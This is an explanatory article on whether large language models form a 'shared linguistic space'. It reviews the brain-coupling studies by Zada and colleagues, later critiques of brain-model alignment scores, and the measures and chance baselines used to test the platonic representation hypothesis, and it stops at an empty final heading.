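# Large language models as a shared linguistic space: what the claim means and the evidence for it

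## What the claim says and the ideas behind it

Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts* that large language models (LLMs) "can serve as a shared linguistic space for communication". An LLM is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It computes a long list of numbers for each word it processes. The neuroscientists meant that these lists can serve as an explicit model of the meanings two speakers must agree on to understand each other. They recorded the brain activity of people in conversation and related both the speaker's and the listener's activity to the same lists, which the LLM GPT-2 computed from the transcript.

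*A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* (Zada, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, described what a model learns as "an explicit model of the shared, context-rich meaning space" that people use. On that wording, the LLM describes what speakers share and is not a medium between them. The people in the study's conversations did not talk through GPT-2.

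Researchers make similar-sounding claims about AI systems without comparing them to brains. Some hold that separately trained models arrange meanings in similar ways. The boldest version, the platonic representation hypothesis, is the conjecture that models converge on one shared representation of reality as they grow. Other researchers translate one model's lists of numbers into another's, or have models exchange such lists instead of text. Any of these can be called a shared space, but evidence for one may be weak evidence for another.

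### From text to vectors

An LLM takes in text as tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Most common words have their own token, while rarer words break into fragments. The notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, show a vocabulary that contains the long word "undoubtedly" but not "bestest", which is split into parts. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, and from then on it works only with vectors. An embedding is a vector that a model uses to represent a word, a sentence or a whole document.

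The numbers for each word come from the words around it. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with ongchoi, a word few English readers know. Anyone who reads about ongchoi sautéed with garlic or served over rice will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach, because spinach appears in the same contexts. Word2vec, a method from 2013, calculates vectors from this kind of evidence. It starts with a random vector for every word and adjusts the vectors slightly as it goes through a body of text. For "apricot jam", it moves the vector for apricot towards the one for jam and away from those for a few randomly chosen words, such as Tolstoy. After enough text, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

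Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, called a static embedding. Zada and colleagues point out that "cold" can refer to a temperature, a personality or an infection, and a static embedding blends all three meanings. A contextual embedding represents a word differently depending on the words around it.

LLMs produce contextual embeddings in layers. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks built as a stack of processing steps, and a token's static vector enters at the bottom. Each layer computes a new vector for every token by combining that token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", and the same sentence with "wide" as its last word. "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the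 road in the second. A model that processes text from left to right has seen the same words in both cases when it reaches "it", so its hidden states there are identical and may contain information about both the chicken and the road. The hidden states first differ at the last word.

A single word therefore has many vectors, and a researcher has to choose which to use. Zada and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. They took the hidden states from the 24th layer and averaged them when a word consisted of several tokens. A hidden state that represents a word in this way is called a contextual embedding, although *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of models that exchange vectors, uses "embedding" only for the vector that enters the first layer.

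Dedicated text-embedding models return a single vector for a whole sentence or document instead of generating text. Developers typically train them on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that related texts get nearby vectors and unrelated texts get distant ones. Search tools use these models to find documents that match a query in meaning even when the wording differs.

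The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely correspond to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct each hidden state closely by combining a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the space, and many respond to something recognisable, such as French text or a mention of money. Researchers can also compare two models by checking whether their features respond to the same things, even where the raw numbers look unrelated.

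### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors v and w is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| |w|)

The sum on top is the dot product, and |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without dividing by the lengths, frequent words would look similar to everything, because their vectors tend to be longer. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

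Jurafsky and Martin calculate the cosine from raw counts of how often a word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

### The same shape in different coordinates

Suppose model A represents three words by two numbers each: dog at (1, 0), puppy at (0.8, 0.6) and tax at (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between any two is their dot product, which is 0.8 for dog and puppy, 0.6 for puppy and tax, and 0 for dog and tax. Model B has the same three points rotated by 90 degrees.

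| Word | Model A | Model B | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| puppy | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| tax | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

Within B, the cosines are again 0.8, 0.6 and 0. But each word's vector in A has a cosine of 0 with the same word's vector in B, as if the two were unrelated, and B's vector for dog is the same as A's vector for tax.

A and B have identical geometry, meaning the same pattern of distances and neighbours, but they don't share coordinates. To share coordinates, the same directions would have to carry the same information in both spaces, so that a readout (a simple rule for extracting something from a vector) fitted on one would work unchanged on the other. For example, the rule that a word belongs to finance if its second number is above 0.7 picks out only "tax" on A, but on B it picks out "dog" and "puppy" and misses "tax".

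Separately trained models should normally give the same word different vectors, and word2vec shows why. Its training objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. Any rotation of a good solution is therefore equally good, and the random starting vectors help decide which one training reaches. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, make the general point that two runs of one algorithm on the same data will give different vectors for "cat", because the information lies in a vector's relations to the others and not in its absolute direction. Models of different design differ even more. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines one network that encodes "fluffy Persian cat" in 512 numbers and another that uses 2,048. A cosine can't be computed between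 two vectors with different numbers of dimensions.

Even within a single model, two languages can have similar structure without sharing coordinates. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, trained transformers on two artificial languages with the same deep structure and different surface rules. Sentences and their translations came to have similar neighbours. But a readout fitted on one language did not work on the other unless the training data included sentences that mixed the two, however much data there was. The terminology is not settled. Doshi and colleagues use "alignment" for shared coordinates, while Ramidi and Scharp use it for common structure in general.

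### Five readings of "shared space"

Zada and colleagues use one model as a common reference, so the space is shared in the sense that two speakers can both be compared with it. If so, the model's vectors should help predict each speaker's brain activity in parts of the conversation not used for fitting, and a fit made on one speaker should also work for the other. The reference depends on the experimenter's choices. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) lists the layer, the tokenization and the way of representing a category among the things that can materially change which items come out as similar. Each comparison also uses only one model, so a successful prediction does not show whether LLMs resemble one another. Two LLMs could each predict brain activity moderately well by capturing different aspects of language, such as sentence structure in one and topic in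 the other.

Two or more models have similar geometry if, when given the same texts, the cosines between pairs of text vectors within each model agree across models better than the chance baseline, which is the score unrelated vectors would get. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar geometry for emotion concepts in five small models, but states that a vector from one model cannot be used in another without a learned alignment.

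If every cosine matched exactly across two models, some rotation or reflection would be guaranteed to align one set of directions with the other. In practice, the cosines match only partly. Two models may both place animals far from taxes but differ in which animals they place close together, and a high average agreement can hide that difference. Even an exact match may not settle which direction in one model corresponds to which in the other. For example, if puppy lay halfway between dog and tax, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, swapping dog and tax would change none of the cosines among the three words, so the geometry alone could not distinguish dog from tax.

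Translatability means that a map from one model's vectors to the other's exists and that someone can find it. If a map is fitted on some texts and applied to others, the nearest vector in the target space should be the correct one far more often than chance. The share of correct matches is called top-1 retrieval. For models A and B, the map is a quarter turn. Maiorca develops another method, which describes each item by its cosine similarities to a few reference items that both models have embedded. With dog, puppy and tax as the reference items, dog becomes (1, 0.8, 0) in both A and B.

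*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that such relative descriptions gave an accuracy of 0.659 across models on an eight-way choice, compared with 0.724 within one model and 0.125 for guessing. What remained of a model's geometry after removing the part common to all models gave an accuracy of 0.407 within that model but only 0.091 across models. A translation between models can evidently work well and still lose information that was usable within the original model.

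In a working channel, one model passes vectors to another, which uses them in its own computation. The receiver should do better at its task with these vectors than with none or with vectors from unrelated text. This is a harder test than retrieval, which only checks whether a translated vector's nearest neighbour is the right one. In the toy space, puppy is 37 degrees from dog, so a translation that misses dog by 18 degrees in puppy's direction still counts as correct. The same error may matter more when a network processes the vector through dozens of further layers, and the vector also has to enter the network at a point where the receiver can use it.

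Copies of one model start with the same coordinates. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that they can exchange stored internal states directly, whereas different models generally need both the format and the learned representations aligned. A high score for geometric similarity does not guarantee a successful exchange. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked at how models handle the same problem in different languages, and found that raising a standard measure of geometric similarity was not enough to make one language's internal features interchangeable with another's. Nor does a working channel prove that two models have similar geometry, since engineers could train a converter between spaces with quite different shapes.

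The most demanding reading is that matching vectors have the same content, meaning they are about the same things. A channel can work without this. A barcode lets a till find the price of a tin of soup, and neither the label nor the scanner needs to represent soup. If two systems' vectors do have the same content, the systems should agree on what a vector applies to, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. Vectors can have matching relations without having the same content. Imagine a third model with violin at (1, 0), viola at (0.8, 0.6) and gravel at (0, 1). The cosines between its vectors are the same as in model A, and a quarter turn would "translate" it into model B, but it contains nothing about dogs.

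Such a coincidence is easy to arrange with three words but much harder with a hundred thousand, which is one reason to take large-scale agreement seriously as evidence about meaning. Ramidi and Scharp do so, but they separate the claim that embeddings have a common structure from the claim that this structure represents the world accurately. In one of their examples, the word for "dragon" should have much the same neighbours, "serpent" and "monster", in English and Portuguese embeddings, even though dragons don't exist.

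## Mapping two people's brains onto one model's embeddings

### The conversations

Surgeons place electrodes directly on the brains of some people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. The electrodes stay in place for days, and patients can take part in research during that time. Zada and colleagues recruited twelve such patients at New York University and had them talk in pairs about anything they liked. The researchers analysed five of the six pairs and excluded the other because its conversation lasted less than four minutes.

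The equipment took 512 readings a second, far more than a brain scanner can take. From these the researchers calculated the strength of the signal between 70 and 200 cycles per second, which rises when nearby neurons fire more. Doctors had chosen the electrode sites for medical reasons, so the electrodes covered only parts of the brain and sat in different places in each patient. The study used only those in the left hemisphere.

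A transcriber typed out each conversation, and software marked when each word began. GPT-2 then produced a contextual embedding of 1,600 numbers for every word in the transcript. About half of the words in a conversation came up only once, and the rest never recurred in exactly the same context. The researchers therefore couldn't average the brain's response to a word over many repetitions, as laboratory studies often do. They needed a rule that predicts the response to any word from its embedding.

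Here, the analyst uses GPT-2's embeddings only to compare the two people's brain activity, and the embeddings don't connect one brain to the other.

### Predicting one brain at a time

An encoding model is a formula that predicts brain activity from features of what a person says or hears. Here the features are the 1,600 numbers in a word's embedding, x₁ to x₁₆₀₀. Apart from a constant, the predicted activity at one electrode is

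ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀

Each weight w sets how much the prediction changes when that number in the embedding goes up by one. Ordinary linear regression picks the weights that give the smallest squared errors on the training words. With 1,600 weights to set and only one conversation to set them from, it would fit a great deal of noise. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

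Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₆₀₀²)

where y is the actual activity, the sum runs over the training words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If there were only one feature, the solution would be w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). Suppose Σxy is 50 and Σx² is 100. The weight is then 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 when λ is 100. The smaller weight fits the training words less closely but often predicts new words better. Zada and colleagues chose λ from 20 values between 1 and 1,000,000, using only the training data.

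The brain prepares a word before saying it and goes on processing it after hearing it, so the researchers fitted a separate regression for each electrode at each of 129 lags, from four seconds before the start of a word to four seconds after. Each lag covered a 250-millisecond window. They also fitted separate regressions for words a person spoke and words they heard. To test the regressions, they cut each conversation into ten consecutive stretches, fitted the weights on nine, and predicted the activity in the tenth. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and around 0 if they are unrelated.

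Many electrodes sat over tissue that has little to do with language. To find the relevant ones, the researchers compared each electrode's score with scores from 1,000 scrambled versions of its signal, which kept the signal's smoothness but broke its connection to the words. They used GPT-2's static embeddings for this step so that the choice of electrodes would not favour the contextual embeddings. This left 203 electrodes for speaking and 133 for listening.

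Averaged over the selected electrodes, the predictions were best about 250 milliseconds before the start of a word in the speaker and about 250 milliseconds after it in the listener. That order makes sense because a speaker plans a word before saying it, and a listener processes it after hearing it. However, the predictions for the listener began to improve before the word started. Zada and colleagues offer two explanations: a contextual embedding contains information about earlier words, which the listener has already heard, and listeners may predict upcoming words.

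### Testing one person's weights on another's brain

Embeddings can predict the activity of both brains well even if the two brains respond to different things. Suppose each embedding has just two numbers, one that is high for words about food and another, unrelated to the first, that is high for words about the past. If the speaker's activity follows the food number and the listener's follows the other, ridge regression will predict both well.

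To test for this possibility, Zada and colleagues took the weights they had fitted on the speaker's brain, used them to predict activity for words in the held-out stretch, and correlated the predictions with the listener's actual activity. In the food example, the correlation would be close to zero. It can be high only if activity in the two brains depends on the embeddings in a similar way. They also ran the test in reverse, from listener to speaker, with very similar results. They call the outcome model-based coupling.

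No two patients had electrodes in the same places, so the researchers averaged the predictions over one person's selected electrodes and compared them with the average activity over the other person's. Pairing every electrode in one brain with every electrode in the other gave similar results, but with weaker predictions. The researchers repeated the comparison for every pair of lags, such as the speaker's activity half a second before a word and the listener's a quarter of a second after it.

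In the preprint, Zada and colleagues found the strongest coupling between the speaker's activity about 425 milliseconds before a word began and the listener's activity about 125 milliseconds after it began. These times may differ from those at which each brain's activity is easiest to predict on its own, because they mark when the two patterns of activity are most alike.

The published article shows the strength of the coupling in graphs and colour maps. The only correlation value in its main text is the threshold for statistical significance, 0.052, which corresponds to about 0.3% of the variance in the listener's activity. A link between the brains could therefore be statistically significant and still very weak. Low correlations are expected in this kind of data, because brain recordings are noisy and a spontaneous conversation can't be repeated to average out the noise. But the significance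 test can only rule out chance, and it gives no reason to think that the embeddings capture most of what two people share when they talk.

### Direct correlation and rival features

Neuroscientists had linked the brains of speakers and listeners before LLMs existed by correlating their activity directly. Zada and colleagues did this too and found strong coupling, again with the speaker ahead. But researchers can't tell from a direct correlation what caused it, because two people in a room also share gestures, facial expressions, tone of voice and background noise. The direct correlation was high over a wide range of lags, whereas the model-based coupling was tied to the moment of each word.

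The model-based score can reflect only what is in the embeddings, which GPT-2 computed from a written transcript. It therefore misses a shared smile, unless the smile happens to go along with particular words, and it also misses a good deal of real communication. The preprint reports that the direct correlation tended to be stronger than the model-based one, so some of what the brains had in common was missing from the embeddings.

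The same test works with any set of features, which allows a comparison:

| Features for each word | Speaker–listener coupling |
|---|---|
| Contextual GPT-2 embeddings | The strongest of the feature sets |
| Static GPT-2 embeddings | Significantly weaker |
| Parts of speech and grammatical relations | Weaker |
| Articulation of the word's sounds | Weaker |
| Embeddings from an untrained GPT-2 | Significantly weaker; a small share of the common variance |
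| Random vectors | Near zero |

The researchers also put the contextual embeddings, the grammatical features and the articulatory features into one regression. The grammatical and articulatory features added almost nothing to the predictions beyond what the embeddings provided, which suggests that GPT-2's embeddings already contain most of the relevant information about grammar and sound. This makes the embeddings good predictors, but it also makes it harder to interpret the result as shared meaning. Zada and colleagues call the whole mixture "linguistic content" and acknowledge that they can't attribute a successful prediction to any one part of it.

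The advantage of contextual over static embeddings also has more than one possible explanation. A contextual embedding separates the meanings of a word such as "cold", but it also contains information about the previous few words. People speak fast enough that brain activity around one word still reflects the ones before it, so some of the improvement may come from information about those earlier words rather than from a more exact meaning for the word itself.

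The researchers replicated the main results with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so the results did not depend on GPT-2 in particular.

The weights of speakers and listeners matched better within a conversation than across conversations. The preprint stated that the relationship did not generalise across conversations at all, but the published article calls it partly specific to the conversation, with reduced generalisation. With five pairs, it is hard to tell why the weights depended on the conversation. Each pair may have settled on its own way of talking, or different topics, such as holidays and films, may use largely different parts of the embedding space.

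### Thirty pairs in two scanners

*Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method to more people and to the whole brain. The researchers scanned 30 pairs of people during live conversation using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that slowly follow neural activity. They again used the same middle layer of GPT-2.

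In the preprint of the study, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) report that pairs of strangers lay in scanners in adjacent rooms and talked for three minutes at a time on set topics, pressing a button to hand over the turn. The researchers excluded one pair because of a scanning problem, which left 58 people. They fitted the regression on four scanning runs and tested it on a fifth, which contained different conversations. Alongside the embeddings, the regression included the rate of words, the acoustics of the recording and the articulation of each sound as competing predictors.

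Speaking and listening had much in common within a single brain. One version of the regression had to use the same weights for both activities, while another could use different weights for each. Shared weights accounted for about 80% of the predictive performance. The overlap was smallest in the early auditory cortex and in the areas that control speech movements, where one would expect hearing and talking to differ.

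The participants also listened to a 13-minute story. Weights fitted to the story predicted brain activity during conversation, but weights fitted to other conversations scored 41% higher for listening and 49% higher for speaking. A code that works for passive listening evidently covers only part of what the brain does in conversation.

The coupling between partners was significant but weaker than the predictions within one brain. It appeared mostly in the right hemisphere, in areas that researchers associate with thinking about other people's minds, and in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, in both hemispheres. Few sites in the left hemisphere's language areas showed significant coupling. The electrode study had found coupling in the left hemisphere, the only one it examined.

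The second study therefore confirms that weights can transfer between two people in conversation, but not where in the brain this happens. Zada and colleagues point out that fMRI may be too slow to detect the left hemisphere's role in short turns, and that language areas vary in position between people. Both explanations are reasonable, but the study doesn't test either directly. fMRI also can't resolve the order of events on a scale of 250 milliseconds. Activity in most pairs of regions matched best at lags within three seconds, and in some pairs the listener's activity came before the speaker's.

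The larger sample helped address whether each pair has its own code. The researchers compared the weights of real partners with those of people who had never spoken to each other. The weights were similar in both groups, but more similar between real partners. Much of the common structure therefore seems to come from speaking the same language, and a smaller part from the particular conversation.

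*Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations* (Schain and Goldstein, 2025) describes work with Whisper, a newer model that converts speech to text. Whisper supplies two embeddings per word, one from the part that processes sound and one from the part that produces text. About 500 milliseconds before a person said a word, the text embeddings predicted activity in Broca's area, a region in the frontal lobe involved in language. The sound embeddings then predicted activity in the motor cortex and, after the word was spoken, in the auditory areas, as the speakers heard their own voices. In listeners, the embeddings predicted activity in the auditory areas first and in Broca's area a few hundred milliseconds later.

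The Whisper analysis supports the basic finding that embeddings can track language in the brain during ordinary conversation. It predicted each person's activity from the embeddings but did not transfer weights from speaker to listener, so it did not replicate the decisive step. The fMRI study did repeat that step, though with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

### How simple features can produce high scores

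Critics have reanalysed older studies of this type and found that some high scores had little to do with language. They focus mainly on an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. A version of GPT-2 scored highest, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variance that was not noise. The result suggested that the brain, like GPT-2, might be optimising for next-word prediction.

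Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings. The first problem they found was how earlier researchers had divided the data. Brain signals change slowly, so measurements taken close together resemble each other, a property called autocorrelation. If a researcher shuffles the measurements before splitting them into training and test sets, most test measurements will have near neighbours in the training set. A regression can then predict the test measurements well by interpolating between those neighbours, regardless of the words.

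To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no linguistic information. The features identified which passage a measurement came from and had similar values at neighbouring moments within it. When data from people reading short passages were shuffled, these features predicted the brain recordings better than GPT-2 did. They accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT-2 explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another. When the researchers kept each passage whole, the ranking of GPT-2's layers almost reversed, and on a dataset of people listening to stories, GPT-2 did no better than chance.

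Keeping passages whole did not remove every difficulty. Feghhi and colleagues next asked how much of GPT-2's remaining success on the passage recordings simpler features could explain. They started with the length of a sentence and its position in the passage, and added more complex features one at a time:

| Features, added in turn | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
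| Static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Embeddings for separate senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The percentages are shares of the variance that GPT-2 explained, which was only 3 to 4% of the total. Static embeddings, length and position accounted for most of that share, and context added little. The third dataset used electrodes on the brain, as in the conversation study, but its five participants read isolated eight-word sentences. In that dataset, a few numbers encoding a word's position in its sentence performed 91% as well as GPT-2.

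Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to more models, methods and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. They concluded that shuffling had contributed to "influential but spurious" results, and that word position and word rate predicted brain activity about as well as trained LLMs did on the datasets they examined. They noted that many studies avoid these mistakes.

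Samuel Nastase, a senior author of the electrode study, responded in *Open reviews* (2025). Nastase agreed that shuffled splits are a mistake for this kind of data, because the test samples are then correlated with the training samples, but attributed the mistake to "a particular thread of papers".

The response is fair for the conversation studies. The electrode study split each conversation into consecutive stretches and the fMRI study held out whole runs, so neither depends on shuffled data. Word position alone is also unlikely to explain the electrode results, because an untrained GPT-2 still encodes position and did much worse than the trained one. Word rate is a more plausible explanation for those results, because the electrode study did not include it as a competing feature. The fMRI study did include it, and the embeddings still contributed something beyond it.

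The finding about static embeddings is harder to dismiss. In the conversations, contextual embeddings did significantly better than static ones, but a statistically significant difference can be small. Feghhi and colleagues also found that context made a modest contribution. They caution that they did not examine datasets with large amounts of data per person, where the gap between simple and complex features may be wider. Calculating a percentage like theirs for the conversations, with position and word rate among the simple features, would help settle how much of the coupling depends on meaning in context.

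### Prediction and the brain's own code

Even without these problems, the scores would not show that the brain represents words the way GPT-2 does. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers to the brain activity, so it succeeds whenever such a sum can extract the right information from the embedding.

Every prediction would stay the same if a researcher rotated all of GPT-2's embeddings, as in the step from model A to model B in the dog, puppy and tax example. Ridge regression would rotate the weights to match, and its penalty depends only on the length of the list of weights, which a rotation doesn't change. The score therefore can't be used to tell whether the brain and the model share coordinates. The transfer from speaker to listener is evidence that the two brains depend on the embeddings in similar ways, and it is a stronger finding about the two people than about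 GPT-2.

Quite different processes could also produce similar information. Schain and Goldstein regard the alignment as a sign of common computational principles, but they note that a transformer processes hundreds or thousands of words at once, while the brain's language areas seem to process them one at a time.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that LLM embeddings predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If the brain and the models shared a mechanism such as next-word prediction, the layers that best predict the brain should stand out on a measure of that mechanism. The researchers tried surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is to the model, and a measure of how far each layer compresses information. Across layers, neither measure tracked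 how well the embeddings predicted brain activity. The researchers concluded that the alignment is more robust than people had thought but less informative about shared mechanisms.

Some evidence favours a closer connection. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between LLMs and fMRI recordings hold under new similarity measures and with fewer dimensions. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language, which suggests that a large network with many activations is not enough to produce them.

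*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports an intervention, which can give stronger evidence of cause than a correlation can. The researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting text. These models got worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the researchers conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A more cautious interpretation is that the models got worse because they lost information about word meaning and grammar, whether or not the brain stores that information in a similar form. If word meaning and grammar are what make brain activity predictable, training a model to predict it badly will tend to damage the model's information about both.

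## Measuring whether different models arrange meanings alike

Good predictions of brain activity don't show that a brain and a model have similar geometry. To test whether two models have similar geometry, researchers usually compare distances directly instead of fitting weights. They give both models the same items, such as sentences, calculate how close each pair of items is within each model, and compare the two patterns.

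The method can also compare a language model with a vision model, which turns images into embeddings. The vision model embeds a set of images, the language model embeds their captions, and researchers check whether images that are close together have captions that are close together. Most of the recent debate about convergence concerns text and images. Results from these comparisons don't carry over directly to pairs of language models, which read the same text and so have more in common from the start.

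### Three measures of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers list the distances between all pairs of items in each model, which makes n(n − 1)/2 distances per model, and rank each list from shortest to longest. The score is the correlation between the two lists of ranks:

RSA = corr(rank(D_A), rank(D_B))

D_A and D_B are the lists of distances in models A and B. Rotating a space or changing its scale doesn't affect the score. Neither does stretching long distances more than short ones, as long as their order stays the same.

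Centered kernel alignment (CKA) depends on the sizes of the similarities and not only on their order. Researchers write each model's embeddings as a table with one row per item and one column per dimension, and subtract the average from every column. If X and Y are the resulting tables, the most common version, linear CKA, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY measures how strongly one dimension of A and one dimension of B rise and fall together across the items. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of items with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other. Rotating or rescaling a whole space doesn't change CKA, but stretching one direction more than the others does. The directions in which the items vary most have the largest effect on the score.

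Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) compares only the items closest to each item. N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The score stays the same however far away the neighbours are, whatever order they come in, and wherever the remaining items lie.

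Suppose two models each place six words on a line:

| Word | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 |
| puppy | 1 | 1 |
| tax | 4 | 20 |
| invoice | 5 | 21 |
| violin | 20 | 4 |
| viola | 21 | 5 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with k = 1 gives a perfect score of 1. But C puts the financial words near the animals and the instruments far away, and D does the opposite, so RSA is only 0.04 and CKA only 0.02. Conversely, if two models placed large groups of words similarly but arranged the words differently within each group, CKA would be high and mKNN with a small k would be low.

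### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models converge on one shared representation of reality, even with different training data and objectives. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and sentences are shadows of the same world, and models that learn from either will increasingly represent that world.

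Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They grouped the models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve and measured mKNN within each group on 1,000 photographs of places. The models that solved the most tasks were the most alike.

Their main experiment compared vision models with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images to captions. They used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and averaged each language model's hidden states over the tokens of a caption. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of the vision model with every layer of the language model and kept the highest mKNN score, with k = 10.

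Language models' alignment scores with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well they predicted text. Larger models usually predict text better, so the scores also rose with size. CLIP scored higher than the other vision models, as expected from its training on captions. But the scores reached only 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

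Their choice of measure affects how strong the evidence for the trend is. They first used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They then switched to mKNN because they thought the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, and they were open about the switch, but the evidence for convergence still comes from a measure they adopted after another had given a weak result. They also found that the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours, which already suggested that the models were coming to agree on which items are close together, and not necessarily on the whole arrangement.

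Huh and colleagues offered several reasons to expect convergence, such as the pressure to solve many tasks at once. Their mathematical argument holds only if images and texts contain the same information, which they often don't. Their example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which a photograph can't easily convey. They therefore suggested a weaker hypothesis, that two models become more similar only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. In a first test, longer and more detailed captions gave higher similarity scores.

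Other researchers question what the models are supposed to converge on. Ramidi and Scharp defend the idea that embeddings share a common structure but reject the platonic version of it. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and Ramidi and Scharp object that such a distribution is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that researchers have not agreed on what the "Platonic object" is. None of the three measures can settle this question, because they compare models with each other, not with the world.

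### How high unrelated models can score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the similarity score expected by chance differs greatly between measures, and that for some measures it rises with the size of the models.

The baseline for mKNN takes only a few steps. If two models are unrelated, an item's neighbours in A give no clue to its neighbours in B. Model A selects k of the other n − 1 items. Each of the k neighbours in B then has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them, so the two sets have k × k/(n − 1) items in common on average. Dividing by k gives the expected score:

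k/(n − 1)

With n = 1,024 and k = 10, the baseline is 10/1,023, or 0.0098. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, d, so wide models have no advantage. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported is about 16 times the baseline.

For CKA, suppose that both models have d dimensions and that all the numbers in their embeddings are independent random draws with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With unlimited items, the covariance between any dimension of A and any dimension of B would be 0. With n items, it differs from 0 by a random amount whose square averages 1/(n − 1). CKA squares these errors before adding them, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. There are d² pairs of dimensions, so the numerator, written in terms of covariances, averages d²/(n − 1).

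The bottom of the fraction compares each model with itself. The variances of the d dimensions contribute about d. When d is much smaller than n, little else matters, and dividing d²/(n − 1) by d gives a baseline of about d/n. For wide models, the random covariances between different dimensions of the same model add roughly another d²/(n − 1) to the bottom. The baseline is then approximately

d/(n + d)

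With n = 1,024 and d = 4,096, d/n is 4, but the score can't exceed 1. The fuller formula gives 4,096/5,120, or 0.80. With d = 768, it gives 0.43. Two models with nothing in common could therefore appear to become much more alike just because both got wider. In real models, many dimensions rise and fall together, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and lowers the baseline. By contrast, RSA's baseline stayed near zero at every width in simulations by Gröger and colleagues.

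Searching over pairs of layers for the highest score raises the scores further. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 pairs. If their noisy scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so both effects can be mistaken for convergence with size.

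### Calibration by shuffling

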